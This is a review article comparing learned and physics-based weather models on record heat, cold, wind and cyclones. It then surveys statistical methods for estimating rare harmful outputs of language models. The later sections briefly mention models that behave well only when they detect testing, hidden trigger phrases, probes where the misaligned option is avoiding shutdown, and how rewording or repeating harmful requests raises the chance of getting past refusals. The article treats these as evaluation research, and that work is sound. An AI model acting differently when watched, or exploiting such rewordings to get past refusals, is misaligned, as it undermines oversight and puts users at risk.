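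Zhang later studied this problem with a second team. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer learned model, Aurora, on records in 2022, checking all four against the same data. The table converts the results, pooled over lead times from 1 to 10 days, into records caught and false alarms per 1,000 records that occurred.

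| Model | Heat: caught | Heat: false alarms | Cold: caught | Cold: false alarms | Wind: caught | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 990 | 513 | 432 | 377 | 617 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 298 | 303 | 178 | 87 | 187 |
| Aurora | 268 | 112 | 353 | 101 | 98 | 55 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 182 | 55 | 41 | 42 | 137 |

HRES caught the most records of every type but also raised the most false alarms. By these counts, a city choosing between HRES and Aurora should prefer HRES if missing a heat record is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For cold and wind records, the threshold is about 2 times. The city could also issue a warning whenever Aurora forecasts a temperature within a degree or so of the record, which would catch more records but also raise more false alarms.

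Scores for extremes make this trade-off too, but less visibly. Besides the squared error on record days, Biegert and colleagues used a threshold-weighted squared error, which covers all days. For a forecast $x$, an outcome $y$ and an old record $t$, its penalties are

$$\text{miss: } (y-t)^2, \qquad \text{false alarm: } (x-t)^2 + 2(x-t)(t-y).$$

If the old record is 40 degrees, the threshold-weighted score gives a penalty of 1 for forecasting 39 when the temperature reaches 41, and a penalty of 3 for forecasting 41 when it reaches only 39. HRES generally ranked first when only record days counted, but with the threshold-weighted score it ranked well behind all three learned models at longer lead times. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that this score arguably favours models trained on squared error, and that it is a poor choice where a missed hazard does more harm than a false alarm.

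They then tried to measure how much information the forecasts contained, apart from any tendency to forecast too many or too few records. For each model, they used the outcomes to convert each forecast into a probability distribution and scored the distributions. HRES no longer had a consistent advantage. In a separate analysis, the four models were about equally good at telling record cases from ordinary ones, with Pangu-Weather slightly worse. The earlier paper that introduced the converted score, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), found GraphCast better than HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time.

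This method measures a model's potential, because it fits the conversion to the same outcomes it uses to score the model. A forecaster who needs a warning today has to fit the conversion to past cases, and few of those will be record-breaking events.

### Learned ensembles and record heat

A model that outputs probabilities does not need such a conversion. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested ensemble forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. The ensembles included the operational versions of FGN and GenCast, which start from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather. They also included IFS-ENS and a version of it with the mean and spread statistically corrected for each place, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

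The table shows their results for record heat. The Brier scores and the ratios in the last column are for forecasts three days ahead, and the share of missed records covers lead times from 12 hours to five days.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over IFS-ENS | Records hotter than every member | Observed records divided by forecast records |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
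| Corrected IFS-ENS | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| IFS-ENS | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |

Both learned ensembles gave better probabilities than IFS-ENS and forecast about as many records as were observed. The corrected IFS-ENS missed as few records as the learned ensembles, but only because it forecast too many, so the share of missed records is a poor measure by itself, for the same reason that errors on record days are. During the European heatwave of July 2022, every member of IFS-ENS forecast too low a temperature for London even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles still gave the observed temperature a substantial probability.

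Wessel and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared two different kinds of forecast. A network trained to minimize squared error predicts the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES produces one possible outcome, which may be extreme. This explains why the learned models in the earlier studies forecast too few records.

This doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors when records occurred. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees, and 40 would be a record. The mean forecast is 35, which is 5 degrees off if the record occurs. A single run that picks one of the two temperatures at random would then be right half the time and 10 degrees off the other half, so its root mean square error is 7.1 degrees. With the same information, a random run from a perfect model has a larger root mean square error than the mean forecast, even on record days.

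HRES must have had some other advantage. It may forecast extremes too readily. It did forecast many more heat records than occurred, but it forecast cold and wind records about as often as they occurred. HRES may also have contained information that the learned models lacked, or the learned models may have fallen short of the true mean near the edge of their training data, as Zhang and colleagues suspect. The experiments do not distinguish between the last two explanations.

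HRES also differed from ECMWF's own ensemble, IFS-ENS. During record-breaking heat, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the ensemble mean in more than 80% of cases, and its errors were much smaller. If HRES were like any other member of the ensemble, it should have been warmer only about half the time. IFS-ENS was evidently worse than HRES at forecasting record heat in 2022, and ECMWF has since increased the ensemble's resolution. The result is good evidence that learned ensembles beat that year's physics-based ensemble, but it does not show that they would beat an ensemble of runs as good as HRES.

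### What counts as a record

The two groups also counted different events as records. Zhang and colleagues compared each temperature with the highest value at any time of day in that month, so a heat record usually had to happen in the hottest hours. Wessel and colleagues kept a separate record for each time of day, so an unusually warm night could also count. This matters because IFS-ENS forecast the number of records much better by day than by night. However, the learned ensembles' overall advantage was larger by day, so warm nights cannot account for that advantage.

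Reference datasets differ on which records occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the analysis that ECMWF uses to start HRES. Only 317,268 appeared in both. Their main results use ECMWF's analysis, on which developers had fine-tuned both learned models. When they checked against ERA5 instead, IFS-ENS had a better Brier score for records at midnight UTC, while the learned ensembles did better at noon UTC. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat IFS-ENS when ERA5 was the reference, but did worst of all the models against ECMWF's analysis. A learned model reproduces the biases of its training data, so it scores better against reference data with similar biases.

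FGN and GenCast also beat IFS-ENS in a more independent check against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, improving the Brier score for records by 7% to 19%. But about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for IFS-ENS. This may be partly because the forecasts describe grid cells roughly 25 km wide, which smooth out local peaks.

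One year of data on one variable is not enough to settle the comparison. According to Physics World, the Geneva and Karlsruhe researchers are now testing probabilistic models themselves.

### Cyclones and strong winds

Wind is harder to forecast than heat. In the comparison by Biegert and colleagues, the learned models that produce a single forecast missed more than 90% of wind records. Evidence from tropical cyclones shows that probabilistic training only partly solves this problem. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones whose winds reached at least 64 knots (119 km/h).

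Each forecast of a storm's location was scored by turning the positions in the ensemble members into a probability map and checking the probability density at the storm's actual position. FGN gave that position a higher density than IFS-ENS did for about 90% of the 41 qualifying storms from 2025, and GenCast did so for 78%. FGN was also better at predicting where the strongest winds would be.

But FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate the strength of those winds, while the average error of IFS-ENS stayed below 10%. ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds, is a more likely cause than squared error. Both models learned from ERA5 before developers fine-tuned them on ECMWF's analysis, and their peak winds fell between those in ERA5 and those in the analysis. Squared error can't be the main cause, because neither model was trained to output a mean, and Chalumeau and colleagues took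 the maximum wind from each member before averaging. If ERA5 is the cause, training on more years of it won't help, but training on data with realistic winds could.

A good average score can hide this weakness. In a separate test on storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast had a better CRPS around cyclones than FourCastNet 3, another probabilistic model, but underestimated peak winds by more in the first six days. All these tests cover only cyclones that formed, so they don't measure how often the models predict a dangerous storm that never appears.

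The results for heat and cyclones are therefore consistent. Learned ensembles can be better at predicting the chance of record heat and the path of a storm, but worse at predicting the storm's strongest winds.

### Perturbing a single-forecast model

Training a probabilistic model takes a lot of compute, so some forecasters may prefer to make an ensemble from a learned model that outputs a single forecast. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, compared four ways of perturbing the starting conditions. They applied each to the networks GraphCast, FuXi and SFNO, and ran 50 members per combination for August 2022, when Pakistan had catastrophic floods and China had a record heatwave.

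Two of the methods add random noise that varies smoothly across the map. At each location, the Gaussian version computes

$$y' = y + s\,\sigma\,\xi ,$$

where $y$ is the original value, $\sigma$ is how much the variable normally varies there, $\xi$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $s$ is 0.35. If the temperature at a place normally varies by 4 degrees, the noise typically changes it by 1.4 degrees. The other version uses Perlin noise, a technique that makes random patterns by blending values between the points of a grid.

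The other two methods use bred vectors, which are perturbations that the model amplifies. The program runs the model from the original starting state and from a slightly perturbed one, takes the difference between the runs after six hours, rescales it and uses it as the next perturbation. After three such cycles, the errors that grow fastest make up a larger share of the perturbation. If two parts start equal and one doubles in each cycle while the other halves, the first is 64 times larger than the second after three cycles. One method scales the result by the weather's normal variation and the other by the model's typical error at 48 hours.

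Almeida and colleagues scored how well each ensemble distinguished extreme days, those above the local 99th percentile, from other days. The score is derived from AUROC and is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. One day ahead, GraphCast with Gaussian noise scored about 0.94 for heat in China, close to the 0.96 of AIFS ENS, ECMWF's probabilistic learned model. GraphCast with Gaussian noise was also significantly better than IFS-ENS up to six days ahead.

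Rain in Pakistan was harder to forecast. GraphCast's best score was about 0.86 one day ahead, and with Perlin noise it stayed above 0.6 until day seven. FuXi fell from 0.83 to 0.32 over the forecast period, and SFNO never reached 0.44. SFNO does not predict rain directly, so a second network calculates it from SFNO's output. That network was trained on ERA5 and not on SFNO's forecasts, which may explain SFNO's low scores.

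Simple noise perturbations worked about as well as bred vectors. In a global analysis, the perturbation method explained less than 10% of the differences in CRPS, while the choice of model explained nearly all the rest. The method explained more of the differences in ensemble spread, 30% to 50% for most variables one day ahead, but its influence then faded as the models' own errors grew. A forecaster with limited computing power would therefore gain more from a better model than from a more elaborate perturbation method.

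The perturbed ensembles did better than single forecasts but worse overall than IFS-ENS and AIFS ENS. Like AUROC, the score does not measure calibration. For Pakistan, Almeida and colleagues add that ERA5 is unreliable for rain, although this should affect the models' ranking less than their absolute scores.

### Events with no precedent

A local record usually has precedents in other places or seasons. A temperature that breaks the March record in Paris is ordinary there in June, and the training data of a global model contain many examples of it. The tests on records therefore do not show how a model would forecast an event with no comparable example anywhere in its training data.

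Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 with FourCastNet, an earlier learned model than FourCastNet 3. They trained five versions on data from 1979 to 2015:

- One version used the full dataset.
- One left out every sample with a Category 3, 4 or 5 cyclone anywhere in the world.
- One left out randomly chosen samples, to show the effect of simply having less data.
- The last two left out such cyclones only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific.

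They then tested these versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version trained on everything and the version with random gaps predicted that the storms would intensify, but the version trained without strong cyclones did not. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every member of that version's ensemble predicted that the storm would weaken. The lowest pressure in any member was about 980 hectopascals, compared with 960 in ERA5 (lower pressure means a stronger storm). When all members share an error, as they did here, the agreement between them can't be used to detect it.

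The network's training data included equally low pressures and strong winds from storms outside the tropics, but pressure and wind are less closely linked in those storms. Examples of each extreme value were therefore not enough without examples of how the values occur together in a strong tropical cyclone.

The versions trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean basin did much better. They still forecast strong storms in that basin, though less accurately than the version trained on all the data. They had evidently learned something about cyclones that didn't depend on location.

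Zhang and colleagues report that GraphCast predicted the extreme rain that hit Dubai in 2024 well, even though it was unprecedented there, and suggest that it could do so because similar events had happened in other regions. The Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, published by the University of Chicago in October 2026, also credits learning from other regions in its full headline. It is probably based on a paper on Dubai by Sun, Hassanzadeh and three others, which *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) lists as in press at *Science Advances*. The Dubai paper's title calls the effect translocation, which means forecasting a kind of event in one region after seeing it only in others. Extrapolation is harder, because it requires forecasting an event stronger than any comparable one in the training data.

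The cyclone experiment is strong evidence that FourCastNet could translocate but not extrapolate, because Sun and colleagues controlled each version's training data. It is weaker evidence about current models, because they tested only FourCastNet, though they expect other learned models to behave in much the same way. They also found that FourCastNet's winds and pressures in cyclones broke a basic physical balance. Chalumeau and colleagues, however, found that FGN and GenCast reproduced the link between wind and pressure in ECMWF's analysis, after adjusting for the models' overall errors in both quantities. But FGN and GenCast were trained on data that included strong cyclones, so nobody yet knows whether they could forecast one without such examples.

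If a model lacks examples of extreme events, simulations could supply them. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding such events from physics-based climate models to the training data, or building physical laws into the networks.

### Withholding known extremes

Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments like the one on cyclones, in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the model. A landmark heatwave, such as the one in Russia in 2010, would be a good candidate because its course is well documented. A full test would need four versions of a model:

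1. One trained on all the data.
2. One trained without the heatwave and the weeks around it.
3. One trained without that heatwave or any comparable one elsewhere in the world.
4. One trained without an equal amount of ordinary weather from the same season.

All four versions would then forecast the heatwave from the same starting conditions. If only the third version failed, the model would be relying on similar events in other regions. If the second failed too, the model would need examples from the region itself. If all four succeeded, the model could extrapolate, at least for that event. The fourth version would show whether a failure came merely from training on less summer weather. In the cyclone experiment, the random gaps controlled for the amount of missing data but probably not for the season, since strong cyclones cluster in certain months.

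The hardest step is deciding which other heatwaves are comparable. The model can still learn from a close match if researchers define them too narrowly, but too broad a definition removes much of the ordinary hot weather from the training data. Retraining takes a lot of computation, which limits the number of events researchers can test. Even if a model succeeded on ten independent withheld events, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

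The test should also use probabilistic models and score their probabilities. If a single forecast falls short of the record, the model may be unable to extrapolate, or it may only be averaging over several possible outcomes. With an ensemble, researchers can check whether the version trained without the heatwave assigns a realistic probability to record temperatures. They would also need to run it on similar summers without a heatwave to count false alarms.

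## Estimating rare failures of AI systems

A developer who wants to know how often an AI system fails badly has the same shortage of data as a flood forecaster. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A test of 10,000 queries has only a 1% chance of finding one, since $1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$. If the public sends 100 million queries a day, the chatbot will give about 100 dangerous answers a day. By the $3/n$ rule, a test of 10,000 queries with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300, which would still allow 30,000 dangerous answers a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million test queries without a failure.

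Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test case than whether it failed.

### The largest errors of a numerical model

When a model predicts a number, every test case has an error, and the largest errors give some indication of how large the next ones could be. Michelucci and Venturini (2025), in *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains*, apply extreme value theory to them in four steps:

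1. Split the data at random, for example into 80% for training and 20% for validation.
2. Train the model and record its largest error on the validation part.
3. Repeat this many times with new splits.
4. Fit a generalised extreme value distribution to the recorded maxima and read off a high quantile, such as the 95% quantile.

One of the paper's datasets is used to predict a measure of disease progression in 442 diabetes patients. Linear regression had an average error of 44.9, and the 95% quantile of its largest error was 177.2. The paper takes this to mean that 95% of errors are smaller than 177.2, but the fitted distribution describes the largest error among the roughly 88 patients in a validation set. If the errors are independent, only about one prediction in 1,700 would miss by more than 177.2, rather than one in 20.

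On another dataset, which covers life expectancy in different countries, the average error was 2.8 years. The paper gives 25.6 years as the 95% quantile of the largest error, but that can't be right, because the paper's fitted parameters imply that no error can exceed about 23.5 years. The quantile calculated from those parameters is 21.3 years, and getting 25.6 requires reversing the sign of the shape parameter.

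Repeated splitting also makes the results look more certain than they are. Every split reuses the same 442 patients, and the patient with the worst prediction is in about one in five validation sets, so most of the maxima probably come from a few patients. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the location parameter, which is close to the typical worst error, is only 152.2 to 152.6. More splits would narrow the interval further without adding information about patients at another hospital.

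The method is more convincing as a way to compare models. On artificial data with noise of at most 5 units, the location parameter was 20.7 for linear regression and lower for two models that combine decision trees, at 8.7 for a random forest and 6.9 for gradient boosting. The random forest's value was only 3.6 on its training data, a clear sign of overfitting. Michelucci and Venturini acknowledge that the method assumes a stable distribution of errors, and they leave classifiers to future work.

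### Forecasting from a small test

A language model's response is usually either dangerous or not, so there is no error size to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. If a model refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, although a single attempt would almost always look safe. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, extrapolate the highest of these probabilities:

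1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each of 100 to 1,000 test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

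On this scale, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-4}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. It should then shrink to 2.25 for 10,000 queries and 1.69 for 100,000, which gives a forecast of $10^{-1.69}$, or about 2%, for the riskiest of 100,000 queries.

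Most of the tests involved requests for hazardous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues used a language model to generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances, then used small subsets to forecast the risk in much larger ones. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specified harmful text, or a key word in it, which they could calculate from token probabilities without sampling responses.

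The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The baseline fits a Gaussian to the scores of all test queries, so ordinary queries determine its forecast for the tail.

| Quantity forecast | Test queries | Queries in use | Error of tail method | Error of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
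| Share of queries above a threshold | 100–1,000 | full set | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, and 86% did when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. The tail method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. This matters because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

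The last row of the table matters because small risks add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is 86%. Jones and colleagues reached 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the 100,000 they had.

A smaller test used sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any response containing a key word as harmful. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average. Another experiment varied the instructions that tell a model what job it has, then asked multiple-choice questions with a misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no instruction in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

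### Measuring a query's risk with fewer samples

Sampling thousands of responses to every test query takes a lot of compute, but sampling only a few can be very misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several open models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their refusals. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token. When it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities and responded 10,000 times to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

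Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They steer the model's hidden states in a direction that makes harmful responses more common, sample from the steered model, and weight each response to correct for the steering. For example, a response that steering makes 1,000 times more likely counts one-thousandth as much. If the steered model differs too much from the normal one, a few responses with huge weights can dominate the estimate. They limit this by blending the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the normal model partway through a response. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

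This approach requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It also relies on another language model to judge which responses are harmful. If that judge wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless responses, a true failure rate of one in a million will look about 100 times too high, and taking more samples won't fix this.

### Outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study a different source of chance, random inputs. Their models always output the most probable next token, and the task is to estimate how often that is a particular token.

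They used small models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. For each pairing of model and input type, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

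Two of the methods use importance sampling on the inputs. One calculates which input tokens tend to raise the target's score and makes those tokens more common, treating each position separately. The other starts from an input and replaces tokens one at a time, favouring changes that raise the target's score, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

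The alternative is to extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers that its units compute. Wu and Hilton's main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the final layer's activations for $n$ random inputs. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that makes the target token more likely and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part to create $n^2$ artificial cases, and counts how many produce the target token.

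Suppose the target appears only when both parts have an unusual value, and each part has one for one input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, one input in a million produces the target, so 65,536 random inputs will probably include none. But about 66 of those inputs will have an unusual first part, and about 66 an unusual second part. Pairing every first part with every second part creates 4.3 billion artificial cases, of which roughly 4,300, or one in a million, produce the target. This estimate is right only because the parts are independent, and two quantities can be uncorrelated without being independent.

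Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \log\frac{p}{q} - 1 ,$$

which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD on average. QLD in turn beat a simpler extrapolation that fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and that was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. Treating positions separately worked best on the smaller models, while replacing one token at a time worked best on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

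Importance sampling can succeed only if it finds inputs that cause the failure, and sometimes nobody can find one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function for which finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible. Anyone who knows how the function works can still estimate the probability of that output by treating all outputs as equally likely. This is why they remain interested in activations despite the results. Here, estimating uncertainty depends on understanding how the network computes its outputs, because there are no examples of the failure to use as evidence.

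### Activations and weights in 2026

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same small models and inputs and found a problem with the earlier ranking. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token, so it returned an estimate of zero. The score above is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

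Parulekar and Liu's replacement score stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also apply splitting to activations instead of simulation runs. Their method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations of ordinary inputs and draws samples from it. At each stage, it copies and slightly moves the samples in which the target token comes closest to being the model's output.

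When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer to be cautious and use QLD, while one with few people to investigate alarms might prefer the new method's less biased estimates.

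Some differences for the rarest tokens are unreliable, since a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. The new method can also find activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate. Nobody has shown that the method works on modern-sized models.

One can also calculate the probability from the weights, without samples. If a unit adds 3 times one input and 4 times another, and both inputs are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, the sum is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that it exceeds 15 is therefore 0.13%. But the next step in a network usually makes the distribution non-Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, track this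 change with cumulants, a series of numbers that starts with the mean and variance and continues with measures of departure from a Gaussian. They update the cumulants layer by layer up to the output.

In networks with four layers of 256 units, the method took about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, while that many samples would almost always give an estimate of zero. Its advantage over sampling in estimating average outputs shrank as networks got deeper, and the most detailed version did worse than sampling at eight layers. The networks all had random weights and Gaussian inputs, so the results do not yet apply to trained language models.

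Wu and colleagues conjecture that such a calculation can match any other estimation method if one also knows how training produced the weights. If they are right, developers could train a model to make a disaster less likely without having seen an example of it. Importance sampling is less useful for this because lowering its estimate amounts to training on failures already found.

### When the assumptions fail

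Most of these methods assume that test inputs resemble real ones. Suppose that only one kind of query causes failures, and it fails 1% of the time. If it makes up one test query in 10,000, the failure rate in testing is one in a million. But if one real query in 100 is of this kind, the real rate is one in 10,000, and a service with 100 million queries a day will have 10,000 failures a day instead of 100. Jones and colleagues did not study such differences between test and real queries.

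Even small differences between test and real queries can change the risk substantially. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, the probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, another open model, the probability for one request rose from about one in a million to 19% in its most harmful rewording. Using 30% of the reworded queries, they accurately predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. But they split the queries randomly, so both groups contained rewordings of the same requests, and the result is weak evidence about new kinds of requests.

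A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophic output over a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in use. This estimate could show that a failure is possible, but it would not measure how often the model fails for real users.

Extrapolation also assumes that the tail continues smoothly. Suppose a phrase occurs in one query in ten million and always causes a failure. A test of 10,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including it, and the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test will almost certainly come from unrelated queries. The forecast would then not account for the phrase, even though it would appear about ten times a day in a system that receives 100 million queries daily.

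Even a smooth tail is hard to extend that far. In the earlier example, the one-in-1,000 elicitation probability could easily have come out at 0.16% or 0.06% by chance, instead of 0.1%. Extending a line through the two points then gives very different estimates of how often a query will produce the unwanted response more than half the time. At 100 million queries a day, such a query would appear every 17 days with 0.16% (once in 1.7 billion queries), but only about once in 2,500 years with 0.06%. Fitting ten points makes the line steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the test set used. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this.

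Failures may also come in groups, because people copy each other's prompts and programs send the same request many times. If each query independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a million queries have a 63% chance of at least one failure. If the queries instead come in batches of 1,000 that all fail or all succeed together, the chance of any failure is only 0.1%, but a failure would affect at least 1,000 queries. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Grouping also weakens tests, since 10,000 queries made by rewording 100 requests may be little better than 100 independent queries at revealing a new kind of failure.

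The estimates are least useful when somebody is looking for failures. If a query has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, a person who repeats it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and 99% in 5,000. Someone who also tries different wordings can do much better. Jones and colleagues simulated people who wanted harmful information but did not adapt to the model's answers, so their forecasts don't cover a determined attacker.

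Developers can also search for failures deliberately, but Jones and colleagues point out that they may find failures that would never occur in practice or miss ones that would. Searching also doesn't measure how common a failure is. Forecasting from typical queries and searching deliberately therefore complement each other, but neither can prove before release that a failure will stay rare.

Jones and colleagues propose continuing to forecast after release, using real queries, so that the forecasts reflect changes in how people use the model. The developer could then see a gradual rise in the highest elicitation probabilities as a warning before the first serious failure. A failure set off by a hidden trigger phrase would come without that warning.
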